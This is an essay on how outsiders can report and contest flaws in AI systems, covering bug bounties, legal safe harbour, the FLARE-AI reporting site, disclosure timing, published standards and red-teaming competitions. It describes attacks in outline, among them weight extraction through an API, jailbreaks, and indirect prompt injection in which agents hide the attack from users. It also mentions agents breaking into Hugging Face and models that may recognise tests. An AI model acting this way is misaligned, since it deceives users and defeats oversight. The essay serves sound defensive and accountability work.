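Longino's tempered equality suggests letting anyone submit a report and deciding afterwards how much weight it deserves. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Another 40 per cent ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports, and 16 per cent accepted reports without paying. Among companies that make the underlying models, only 8 per cent lacked a channel. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, identified no public bug bounty at four of them.

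A channel for reporting ordinary security bugs may be useless to someone who has found that a chatbot encourages self-harm. Only 18 per cent of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied mentioned AI in their policies, and those that did disagreed about which AI faults to accept.

Opening a channel to everyone also invites many bad reports. The code-hosting company GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private programme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A private programme can make the workload manageable, but newcomers lose out if staff then read the public queue less carefully. Security researchers have suggested a gentler remedy, using software to group near-identical reports so that staff read only one from each group.

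A report is only useful if the critic could examine the system. Anyone with an account can discover that a model gives bad medical advice in Portuguese. But the same model may run in several versions and modes, on the developer's website and inside other companies' products, and users often can't tell which one they are using. Developers need those details to find the fault, so a good venue would let the reporter attach a session number that staff could use to look them up in their own records.

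Other questions require much deeper access. Someone who suspects that a model recognises tests may want to run thousands of automated queries or inspect activity inside the model, and developers usually reserve such access for evaluators they have chosen. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes OpenAI's network of outside red teamers. The company selects members through an application process and commissions their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. This work can produce valuable evidence, but it doesn't satisfy the venue condition because the company picks both the critics and the questions.

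### Protection from lawsuits and bans

A researcher who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, to test whether it refuses, looks just like someone who wants the weapon. The company may suspend the researcher's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore calls for a legal safe harbour, which protects researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects their accounts from suspension.

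More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such protection in March 2024. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited outside safety research, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards to assess national security threats. Several companies did protect research on traditional security problems, such as break-ins to user accounts. But an essay with the same title as the 2024 paper, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, points out that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. That protection is weak in a dispute, because the company that might sue also decides whether it applies.

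Account bans are a more common risk than lawsuits. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. Researchers are presumably a tiny fraction of these users, but with enforcement on that scale, a researcher whose tests resemble misuse can't count on anyone noticing the difference in time to save the study.

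In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith researchers, exempts them from terms of service that would restrict their research, and will confirm that they acted in good faith if someone else sues them. Researchers have to design their tests to avoid harm, and may lose the protection if they withhold findings until somebody pays. The statement contains no explicit promise to keep researchers' accounts open, although the exemption from the terms of service may imply one. It also covers only the adopting company's systems, so a researcher testing an airline's chatbot that runs on another firm's model might need protection from both companies.

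It is harder to establish which developers now offer safe harbour. HackerOne's launch announcement (2026) named no company that had adopted the wording. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67 per cent of the 48 policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of the 120 that did not, which comes to about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five. A clause written for ordinary hacking may not cover someone testing whether a model lies. In 2024 the protections at Cohere and OpenAI already extended somewhat beyond traditional security research. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that Anthropic, in its terms, supports a researcher's right to publish vulnerabilities but asks to coordinate the timing. Before starting work, a researcher would still have to read each company's policy closely and perhaps pay a lawyer to review it.

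Outsiders have some leverage over developers. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the 2025 proposals include urging governments, when buying AI systems, to favour those open to third-party evaluation. Evaluators can also make their cooperation conditional. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, warns that it may not give developers advance notice of a flaw unless they have a reasonable policy that offers safe harbour.

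### A report's path through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, an open-source website, is the most complete attempt to build the reporting system that the 2025 proposals called for. Before designing it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing systems from developers, security agencies and AI incident databases. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, nine gave reporters a way to make the issue public, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. Many AI researchers the team spoke to did not know that these channels existed.

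The team then consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Those who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted a lot of detail. Some of the security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and complained about confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. Nine of the experts worked at companies that develop or host AI, and 14 worked at universities. The organisations were mainly North American and European, which the team acknowledges as a limitation.

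The paper includes a sample report about an attack on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had meant to keep the numbers in the final layer of two models secret, but the attacker recovered them by sending carefully chosen queries through the interface that programmers use.

The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves abuse material, the process stops, because even possessing such material can be a crime, and the site explains which authorities to contact. The other two answers determine whether the report is classified as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions follow. In the sample, both answers are yes, so the report also covers the attacker's goal and the access the attack required.

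Only six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. A reporter with more to say can fill in up to 30 fields. In the sample, the reporter uses the extra fields to explain how to reproduce the attack, rate its severity as high, and warn of plans to publish within 30 days. Recipients told the team that they badly need to know about publication plans, yet only two of the 12 existing forms included a question about them.

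At the end, the site produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download it without sending it to anyone, or choose from recipients the site suggests based on the system and the type of flaw. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, partly because a collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for thieves.

The delivery of reports is still unfinished. When the site opened on 1 July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. The team does not appear to have announced full delivery since then. The site can already send reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which handles software vulnerabilities that affect several companies. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across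 AI Platforms* explains that the center's specialists will review each report and, if it merits action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public identification number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

Longpre and colleagues leave measuring whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs to future research. So far, the evidence for the design is that its intended users helped shape it.

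A reporting form for outsiders cannot capture what only a company's staff have seen. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Californian officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending such rules to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation presented SAFE, a platform for sharing incidents and near misses across the industry, according to *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* (Antipov, 2026). Outside critics would benefit most if some of what companies share there also became public.

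### When publishing a flaw helps attackers

The best argument against open venues is that attackers can read public reports too. Instructions for getting past a model's safeguards are useful to the developer who has to block the attack, and at least as useful to someone who wants to use them immediately.

A calculation shows when this argument succeeds. Suppose that 10 attackers already know about a flaw, and that the developer, told privately, would take 60 days to fix it. That gives 10 × 60 = 600 attacker-days of exposure. Publishing the details at once might attract another 90 attackers but push the developer to fix the flaw within 15 days, which gives 100 × 15 = 1,500 attacker-days, so private notice is better. But if the developer would ignore a private report, the 10 original attackers alone would reach 1,500 attacker-days after about five months, and the total would keep rising.

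This is the argument for delayed disclosure, in which the developer gets the details first and the public gets them after a deadline. Most of the benefit comes from developers knowing that the deadline is real. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, generally allows no more than 60 days for security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems. A developer can get longer by agreement if it is honestly trying to fix the problem.

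Delay is harder to manage when a flaw affects many companies. If a reporter notifies 12 developers and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is about 22 per cent. Someone also has to decide who hears first. FLARE-AI leaves that choice to the reporter. Under OpenAI's plan for handling software flaws that AI systems discover, described in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), the maintainers of the affected software decide. They know best who depends on the code, but publication may also embarrass them.

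For some flaws, immediate disclosure is better. If a chatbot flatters users or handles a mental health crisis badly, publishing the flaw gives attackers almost nothing and lets people choose a safer product. Transluce treats such behavioural flaws case by case, considering whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Often no quick fix exists because nobody knows how to train the behaviour out, so delaying disclosure achieves very little.

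Restricted disclosure means only selected people ever see the full details. It suits flaws that are dangerous and impossible to repair. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, so publishing a method for getting nerve agent instructions out of that model would help attackers indefinitely. Transluce reserves the right to withhold such details. It may also withhold some of the prompts that exposed a less dangerous flaw, since a developer who has seen all of them could block those exact prompts without fixing the underlying flaw.

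Restricted disclosure can hide embarrassing information as easily as dangerous information, and it leaves few critics to notice a mistake they all share.

### Withholding details in public

The philosopher Heather Douglas, who builds on Longino's work, offers a way to limit this problem. Douglas accepts that a society may put some research off limits, such as work on new biological weapons, but thinks it must do so publicly. The restriction should define what it forbids as precisely as possible, come with good reasons, and leave researchers as much freedom as those reasons allow. Douglas is writing about which topics and methods scientists may pursue, so applying these tests to the details of AI flaws extends her idea.

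A vague restriction can deter more research than it forbids. Douglas gives the example of the US Congress barring the Centers for Disease Control in 1996 from funding research that would promote gun control. In response, researchers avoided studying the effects of guns on public health altogether. Terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" can discourage AI researchers in the same way, since hardly anyone outside the company knows how much the term covers.

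Under Douglas's tests, a venue that withholds the nerve agent method would still publish a notice naming the model, explaining that testers had obtained dangerous chemical instructions, and giving the success rate. The notice would also state that the venue was withholding the prompts and answers, why it was doing so, who had seen them, and when someone would reconsider the decision. A notice that said only "We cannot share sensitive information" would fail the tests, because readers couldn't tell how much was being withheld.

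Outsiders can dispute such a notice without seeing the withheld details. A chemist might object that the instructions are already in a textbook, or a statistician might object that 20 attempts are too few to support the stated success rate. If an objection depends on the withheld details, the venue should name reviewers from outside the developer who are allowed to read those details and report back. The reviewers should include people who doubt the original finding, because a panel of the developer's friends would probably share the developer's assumptions.

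The notice should also explain what would reopen the matter. After decades of errors and fraud, the French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer consider claims of perpetual motion machines. Critics called this tyranny, but Douglas thinks it was reasonable, partly because an inventor with a machine that plainly worked could still have changed the Academy's mind. For a withheld flaw, the grounds for reopening might be proof that developers have fixed it in every affected system, or that attackers already have the method.

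Sometimes even a bare notice is dangerous because it shows attackers where to look. The venue could then delay the notice too, for a fixed period, provided it had already published a rule allowing this. Outsiders would at least know that secret cases could exist, and could count them later.

### Signs that a venue exists only on paper

About a quarter of the 96 companies without a reporting channel in the study by Piao and colleagues still had a web page about security. Other companies have a reporting form, but their terms of service prohibit the testing needed to fill it in. An outsider can discover either problem in an afternoon by reading these pages and the terms of service together.

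The lack of a deadline for responding to reports is another bad sign. Among policies that mentioned AI, 65 per cent contained some commitment about response times, compared with 31 per cent of the others, and some companies offered only to reply "as soon as possible". Deadlines matter most where researchers must stay silent while they wait. One programme in the Future of Life Institute index requires them to keep all findings confidential until the report is closed. If a company can leave a report open indefinitely, it can use such a rule to prevent publication.

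Private programmes are difficult to judge because outsiders cannot read their rules. A company could still publish how many people it has invited, how many reports they have submitted and how many of those reports have become public. If none have become public after several years, the programme may be helping the company's engineers, but it has given the wider community nothing to criticise.

The most direct check is for a regulator or a university to report a harmless, well-documented flaw from an ordinary account, without identifying itself, and see whether the company acknowledges it by the date promised in its policy. It could also report the same flaw under a famous researcher's name, with that researcher's permission, and compare the replies.

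## Agreeing what counts as a fault

A developer that receives a flaw report can reply that the behaviour is not a fault. Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot gave a strict diet plan to a 15-year-old. The developer might answer that the plan was medically sound, while the tester thinks no chatbot should give one to a child. Running the chatbot again would not settle this, because they disagree about what the chatbot should do.

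Longino's public standards are meant for this situation. If the developer has published a rule against giving diet plans to children, the tester can point to it instead of having to persuade anyone that the issue matters. The developer then has to fix the behaviour or show that the report is mistaken. If the standards are about safety, the developer also doesn't have to answer someone who merely dislikes the chatbot's cheerful tone.

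That protection becomes a problem when the critic's complaint is about the standards themselves.

### A tension in Longino's account

Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, points out that two of Longino's principles conflict. The first is that a community's goals should be open to criticism, and that the community must respond by defending or revising them. The second is that criticism requires a response only if it is relevant to the community's goals. The first principle therefore requires the community to answer a critic who rejects its goals, while the second allows it to ignore that critic.

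Requiring criticism to serve the community's goals is often sensible. If economists want a model only to predict how firms set prices, there is little point in complaining that it misdescribes how managers think. But the requirement is harder to apply to Lari's main example. Some feminist economists argue that economics should study everything people do to secure their well-being, including unpaid work such as raising children, and should make more use of interviews and fieldwork. Most economists see their discipline as a particular way of thinking, built on rational choice and formal models, so this criticism does not help them reach their goals, and they have mostly ignored it. In 1995 a leading mainstream journal published a paper by the feminist economist Julie Nelson that challenged the definition of economics as the study of rational choice, but Lari could find hardly any references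 to it in mainstream journals.

Lari's solution is to separate two levels of discussion. At the first level, people take a goal as given and argue about how to reach it. For example, they might ask whether field experiments give results general enough to be useful in development economics. Criticism at this level has to serve the goal. At the second level, people argue about whether the goal is worth pursuing, or whether a different group should pursue it. Requiring critics at this level to serve the goal they are disputing would be circular. Instead, they can show that their criticism is relevant by appealing to a widely accepted purpose of science in general, such as improving human welfare. The feminist economists pass this test because they appeal to equality and justice.

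Critics who pass the test deserve a response, but they may still be wrong. Economists could reply that sociologists already know how to do the interviews, or that the new work would displace something more valuable. Lari does not rule out that such a reply is correct, but complains that the two sides have hardly debated the question.

### Two channels for complaints

Lari does not discuss AI, but a venue could use the two levels to sort complaints about AI systems. It could run a failure channel for complaints that a system fails the stated standard, and a standards channel for complaints that the standard is wrong.

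| | Failure channel | Standards channel |
|---|---|---|
| What the critic has to show | Evidence that the system falls short of a published goal or rule | A harm or a group of people that the standard neglects, and a widely accepted purpose that makes this matter |
| What the developer owes in reply | A repair, or evidence that the report is mistaken | A revised standard, or a reasoned defence of the existing one |

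Some critics will accept the developer's goal but think the developer's test measures progress towards it poorly. Their complaints belong in the failure channel, since Lari counts arguments about methods as first-level when the goal is not in dispute. The published standard therefore has to state the goal as well as the test.

Critics will often pick the wrong channel. Lari notes that a complaint about methods is really about goals if accepting it would change what the community is trying to do. Staff can use this to sort complaints by asking what would have to change if the critic were right. If the system or the test would have to change, the complaint belongs in the failure channel. If the goal would have to change, it belongs in the standards channel. Staff should move a misfiled complaint, not reject it. They should also avoid judging a complaint about the standard by whether the system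 meets that standard. For example, if someone thinks the test left out their patients, telling them that the model passed doesn't address their complaint.

The standards channel needs limits, or the developer would receive more criticism than it could handle. Lari keeps two from the existing literature: critics should not keep repeating a point after an adequate reply, and the work of replying should not fall unfairly on a few people. A developer could answer 300 letters about the same omission with one published response. The current standard should also stay in force while people argue about it. Otherwise a developer whose system had just failed could escape the result by disputing the standard.

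### A medical chatbot that passes its test

Suppose a company sells a chain of clinics a chatbot that answers patients' questions. The company's stated goal is accurate medical answers in English. The chatbot meets the company's standard if doctors accept at least 95 per cent of its answers to 2,000 test questions, and they accept 98 per cent. But many of the clinics' patients write to the chatbot in Somali, and it answers in Somali. A nurse collects 200 of the Somali answers and finds that 60 are wrong, some of them dangerously.

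The nurse submits the findings to the failure channel. Staff there confirm that the answers are wrong, but the stated goal covers only English, so the chatbot still meets its standard. If the venue had only this channel, the case would end here. Instead, staff forward the complaint to the standards channel, where the nurse has to connect it to a widely accepted purpose. This is easy, because almost everyone agrees that software for advising patients should not injure them. The company must now respond to the nurse.

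The company could reasonably respond in several ways. It could start testing in Somali. It could make the chatbot decline questions in Somali and refer the patient to an interpreter, much as an economist might leave the interviews to sociologists. Or it could argue that the same money would prevent more injuries if spent on checking children's doses. It would need figures to support this argument, and even then the argument would not justify letting the chatbot keep answering in Somali.

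Suppose the company starts testing in Somali by replacing 50 of the 2,000 English questions, but keeps a single average. A chatbot that gets 98 per cent of the remaining 1,950 English questions right has 1,911 correct answers. That is over 95 per cent of 2,000, so it would pass even if every Somali answer were wrong. *The Benchmark Trap* cites experiments by Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi in which averages hid weaknesses in this way.

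A better standard would require 95 per cent of answers to be correct in every language the chatbot answers in. The nurse's sample, with 70 per cent correct, would then be evidence of a failure, and the next person to find such a problem could report it straight to the failure channel.

Separate pass marks require enough questions in each language. With only 50 Somali questions, the chatbot would need 48 acceptable answers to pass. A chatbot that is really 97 per cent accurate would fail this test about 19 per cent of the time, and one that is 90 per cent accurate would pass about 11 per cent of the time. With 500 questions, each of these mistakes would happen less than 1 per cent of the time.

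### Who writes the standard

*The Benchmark Trap* argues that omissions like the company's leaving out Somali are systematic, though this one might have been an accident. The paper is about benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Most popular benchmarks test only English, and the better-known ones for less common languages are usually translations or adaptations of English originals. A few elite, mostly Western institutions write the most influential benchmarks, and developers work on whatever those benchmarks measure.

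The paper borrows from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young the idea of structural injustice, in which people can unintentionally cause systematic harm by following ordinary practices. It calls the injustice in benchmarking avoidable because the large AI companies have the power to change the practices. It also repeats a complaint that volunteers who compare chatbots' answers on public websites can only give ratings in a fixed format, with no room to deliberate or dissent. The volunteers therefore have something like a failure channel but no standards channel.

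The paper goes too far in concluding that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and shut people out. A test can neglect some people and still measure something real, as the clinic chatbot's English test did. But the criticism is a good reason to involve outsiders before anyone writes the questions. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators and a system's stakeholders define the problem and the goals together before testing begins, though choosing the stakeholders is a separate problem.

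Outside authors are not automatically independent. The research organisation Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. OpenAI paid for it, and the two organisations kept this secret until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised the model's FrontierMath score. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the benchmark. This doesn't show that the score was wrong, but readers who didn't know about the arrangement could not take it into account.

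Developers have useful knowledge, since their engineers have usually seen failures that nobody else has. The developer could draft the standard, and outsiders could then add requirements that the developer cannot delete. The published version should name everyone who wrote or paid for it.

### Categories and pass marks

Whoever defines the faults also has to decide whether to use a fixed list of harms or let each community write its own. A fixed list makes it possible to compare systems and would help with the incompatible categories that reporting systems now use. But people can agree on a label without agreeing on what it means. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition.

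A locally written list can include harms that a general one would miss. The clinics might add "ignores fasting when advising a diabetic patient about insulin", because many of their patients fast during Ramadan. A tester working from the heading "medical misinformation" might never think to try that. But if 400 clinics each wrote their own list, no developer could test against all of them, and nobody could compare the results. A short fixed list of broad harms, with local entries filed under each, would probably work best. The insulin entry could go under "unsafe advice about medicines", where other clinics could find and reuse it.

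The people setting the standard must also choose between a pass mark and a reasoned judgment. Schwartz and colleagues observe that benchmarks rarely define adequate performance for a particular policy. A pass mark fixed in advance provides that definition and makes a failure hard to explain away. But it is only as good as the measure it is applied to. Suppose 20 of every 2,000 messages from patients describe an emergency. A chatbot that told everyone to rest at home would be right 99 per cent of the time and miss every emergency.

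A panel of doctors would notice this at once, but a panel can be persuaded to excuse a bad result. The standard could therefore use the pass mark as a minimum and also require a written judgment from the panel. The panel could reject a system that passed the test but not approve one that failed it.

### Stating what a test is for

Even a well-written standard can mislead people who use the results for something else. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, describes how this happens with measures of scientific quality. People redescribe a narrow measure in broader terms, then use it for other purposes that those terms seem to cover, which Lee calls inference by false ascent. The journal impact factor, for example, originally helped librarians decide which journals to buy. It came to stand for "scientific impact" in general, and then people used it to judge individual articles and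 researchers.

Lee's main case is a set of machine-learning models that predict whether a study's findings will replicate, meaning that repeating the study will confirm them. Their creators trained them on 96 psychology studies that other scientists had repeated, and on those scientists' verdicts on whether each repeat had succeeded. The models then correctly predicted such verdicts for 65 to 78 per cent of new studies.

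The scientists had judged only 39 per cent of the repeats successful. But when they combined the original and new data, 68 per cent of the studies showed a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Some epidemiologists think the combined data are a better guide to how much confidence a claim deserves. The models' creators still promoted the models as a way to improve confidence in findings, although the training data were poorly suited to that purpose.

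Lee therefore proposes a norm called critically engaged pragmatism, under which scientific communities should vigorously scrutinise the purposes of AI tools that evaluate science and how reliable the tools are for each purpose. Lee uses Longino's four conditions to organise this scrutiny but concedes that they can't guarantee agreement. An abstract of *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* adds that the makers of these tools should report how they designed, trained and benchmarked them, and that reporting practices should change as people discover new errors and ways to game the tools.

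The norm concerns tools that assess research, but it would be just as useful for tests of AI systems. "Doctors accepted 98 per cent of the chatbot's answers to our English questions" can easily become "98 per cent accurate" in a sales brochure, and then "safe for patients" in a clinic's purchasing decision. A published standard could discourage this by listing the decisions its test is meant to support and some it is not meant to support. If a clinic used the English score to justify giving the chatbot to Somali speakers, a critic could point to the line in the standard that the clinic had ignored.

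Lee contrasts two views about who should choose the purposes. The philosopher Julian Reiss would let the wider political community decide what measures used in public policy are for. Longino describes debates about goals as part of the critical discussion within scientific communities. Reiss's view seems better suited to a medical chatbot, because the patients bear the risk. A standards channel would let patients challenge the purpose of a test without having to vote on every technical detail.

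### When experts have to explain themselves

Published standards make experts answerable to people who may not understand their work. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen argues that this can make the experts worse at their jobs. Non-experts can't follow many of the real reasons for what experts do. Some reasons take years of training to understand, and others are hard for even the expert to put into words, as when a paediatrician sees at a glance that a baby is ill. Experts who must justify their actions to the public therefore feel pressure to give reasons that outsiders can follow, and this distorts what they say and do.

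The effect gets worse as the oversight gets stricter. Under loose oversight, experts may act as before and invent an acceptable reason for the paperwork, a danger the philosopher Onora O'Neill had already identified. If overseers can check the reasons, experts may avoid doing anything they can't publicly justify. Eventually they may adopt the public measure as their own goal. Nguyen cites research on American law schools, whose administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other values. Within a decade, most seemed to treat the rankings as their main goal.

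Success can even lower a score. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would score worse on that part of the rating.

Something similar could happen to a red team. An experienced tester might notice that a model's refusals are oddly uniform and suspect that it has recognised the test. If no category on the form covers this, the tester may spend the week on requests that produce countable failures instead, which would make the team easier to audit but worse at finding faults.

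Critics from outside could have the same difficulty. Nguyen uses the term "intimate reasons" for reasons that only people with a shared experience can fully appreciate. Somali patients might know that a phrase the developer finds polite would discourage an older relative from seeking help. If the standards channel required a benchmark score as proof, the developer might never learn of it. The channel should accept testimony from people who know the community, at least as grounds for investigating.

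Nguyen does not want to abolish transparency, and some of the best replies come from the same paper. Nguyen argues that transparency is especially justified when experts lack part of the expertise they need. The example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its developers had to choose between different ideas of fairness, and skill at machine learning does not make anyone an authority on fairness. The engineers behind a medical chatbot are in the same position when they decide whose health problems to test for, so outsiders should be able to dispute that decision.

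Nguyen also distinguishes between the public setting a broad goal and fixing the exact measure of success. The public could require safe advice for every patient the clinics serve, and leave doctors and statisticians to work out how to test for it. Other experts could then check the details, since they would understand more of the real reasons. But the public would have to trust those experts too, and Nguyen thinks this moves the problem to another group of experts without solving it.

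The kind of openness people ask for also matters. In *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, Metzen distinguishes between disclosing information, making it understandable to an audience, and being accountable. One form of accountability, which Metzen calls deliberative, means giving reasons that others can criticise and then considering their objections. This is close to what Longino asks for, and it lets different people examine different reasons. A statistician can question the sample size while a patient questions the goal, and nobody has to reduce the whole verdict to a number that everyone understands.

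Experts can also justify a conclusion without explaining how they first thought of it. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) similarly argues that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct helps people contest it more than access to the algorithm's inner workings does. For example, the tester who noticed the uniform refusals could test the hunch with an experiment and publish the result. Critics could examine the experiment even if the tester could never explain what had seemed odd.

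This reply works only if the tester has time to follow the hunch. A red team could set aside a fifth of its hours for work that fits no category, and let an expert's unexplained suspicion delay a release for a few days. Declaring a system safe should still require reasons that others can examine. This rule would cause some false alarms, and experts who correctly sensed that a system was harmless would have to wait while they gathered evidence. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a chatbot that advises patients, though probably not for one that recommends films.

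## Deciding who takes part and how much each voice counts

Even with good published standards, a venue has to decide whose complaints to hear and what to do when the people judging them disagree. Longino's condition of tempered equality is a starting point, but the rules suggested here for admitting people and counting votes go beyond what she proposed.

Anyone should be able to report a fault, but the panel that judges reports has few seats, and Longino's tempered equality does not require giving one to everybody. A statistician should have more influence on whether 50 test questions are enough, and a nurse on how a frightened patient will respond to the AI's answer. Both have to earn that influence by giving reasons other people can check.

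A participant's views should count for less if they refuse to engage with criticism. If a reviewer keeps repeating a claim without addressing the reply to it, the panel can stop spending time on that claim. The reduced weight should apply only to the subject in dispute and end when the person responds. Otherwise a company could permanently exclude a troublesome critic after one bad argument.

Rank and money alone should not give anyone more influence. A panel could first read arguments without names, so that members judge a chief scientist's objection before they know who made it. A company that pays for an evaluation could nominate some reviewers, but someone else should choose the majority.

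### Hicks's puzzle

In *The Fate of Knowledge* Longino wrote that potentially dissenting voices "must be cultivated". In 2011 the philosopher D. Hicks pointed out that this seems to apply to racists and sexists as much as to the women and minorities whose exclusion Longino criticised. Hicks's example was Nazi race science. A community without any Nazis lacks a perspective, so Longino's account appears to require it to seek some out.

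The most common reply is that racist scientists have lost their standing under the uptake condition, because they have failed to answer serious criticisms of their work. Borgerson also accepts a mild version of the conclusion, that a community should let even bigots express their views and should consider those views. Kristina Rolin argues instead that racist ideologies violate tempered equality from the start, because they deny some people intellectual authority on the basis of who they are.

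Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, rejects the reply from uptake. The reply is hard to apply, because researchers who attribute racial inequality to genes say their opponents are the ones who have not responded, and settling this takes a long technical argument. More importantly, Hicks thinks the reply gives the wrong reason, since a Nazi who courteously answered every objection would still be a Nazi. Hicks's own objection is moral and, like Rolin's, appeals to relational equality, the idea that people should deal with each other as equals and not as superiors and inferiors. Funders, journals and conferences can act on this objection without banning anything. They can demand a stronger case before they support such research, and should raise the bar as the foreseeable harm increases.

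Hicks accepts that this gives up neutrality between controversial values. I find the moral argument convincing, but it would be risky to let an AI developer apply it, since a company can easily persuade itself that its critics are harmful. Rolin's reply suggests a narrower rule, under which someone who thinks that people of another race are not worth listening to should not sit on the panel, because they can't fairly judge those people's complaints. Staff should still check that person's reports, since a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent is equally dangerous whoever discovers it.

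The rule also does not require a venue to recruit racists in order to learn how they might misuse a system, since a tester can type the requests a racist would make without sharing the beliefs behind them.

### Recruiting red teamers

Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations, tried three ways of recruiting people in late 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes them.

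The first exercise was part of a pilot called ARIA (Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI), run by the US standards agency NIST. Any adult living in the United States could enrol online, and 457 people did. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

For a follow-up at a cybersecurity conference that October, the organisers chose red teamers from the pilot's 30 highest scorers. Two teams tested office software from four suppliers and assessed whether NIST's own list of AI risks was useful for red teaming. This is close to tempered equality in practice, because anyone could enter, people who did well got more responsibility, and they could criticise the standard as well as the systems. But a score measures only what the qualifying round rewards. A nurse who would spot dangerous advice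 about insulin might miss the top 30 because they were bad at extracting film spoilers.

The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. The usual contrast between crowds and experts doesn't apply here, because an ordinary speaker of a language may be a better judge of whether an answer in it is insulting than a security specialist who has to use a translator. In Kitcher's terms, recruiting such speakers addresses the Interest problem by bringing in people whose concerns the developer might not have tested.

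Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public exercises produce meaningful results, but they give almost no counts of the faults found. Their account shows that governments can recruit these groups, but not that 457 volunteers find more faults than a handful of professionals would, or that the top 30 find more faults than 30 people chosen at random would.

### What the large competitions found

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs competitions with far more published numbers. Participants try to get AI agents (models that can use tools such as email or a web browser) to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later one.

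| | 2025 competition | Competition reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attempts | just over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Success rate by model | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The similar overall success rates do not show that security stayed the same, because the scenarios differed. In most of the later competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it.

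The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation emphasises in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that participants successfully attacked every model at least once. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so a developer that had stopped testing halfway would have had no reason to think it had found most of the problems. However, many of those successes may have been variations on the same few faults.

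Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results, so the size of the crowd does not explain all of this. The leaderboard that Gray Swan (2025) published for the earlier competition shows the same pattern. The top ten people, about half a per cent of the participants, had 8,955 distinct successes between them, at least 14 per cent of the total. The top five tied at 924 each. Since 44 scenarios multiplied by 21 models also comes to 924, they may have succeeded in every scenario against every model.

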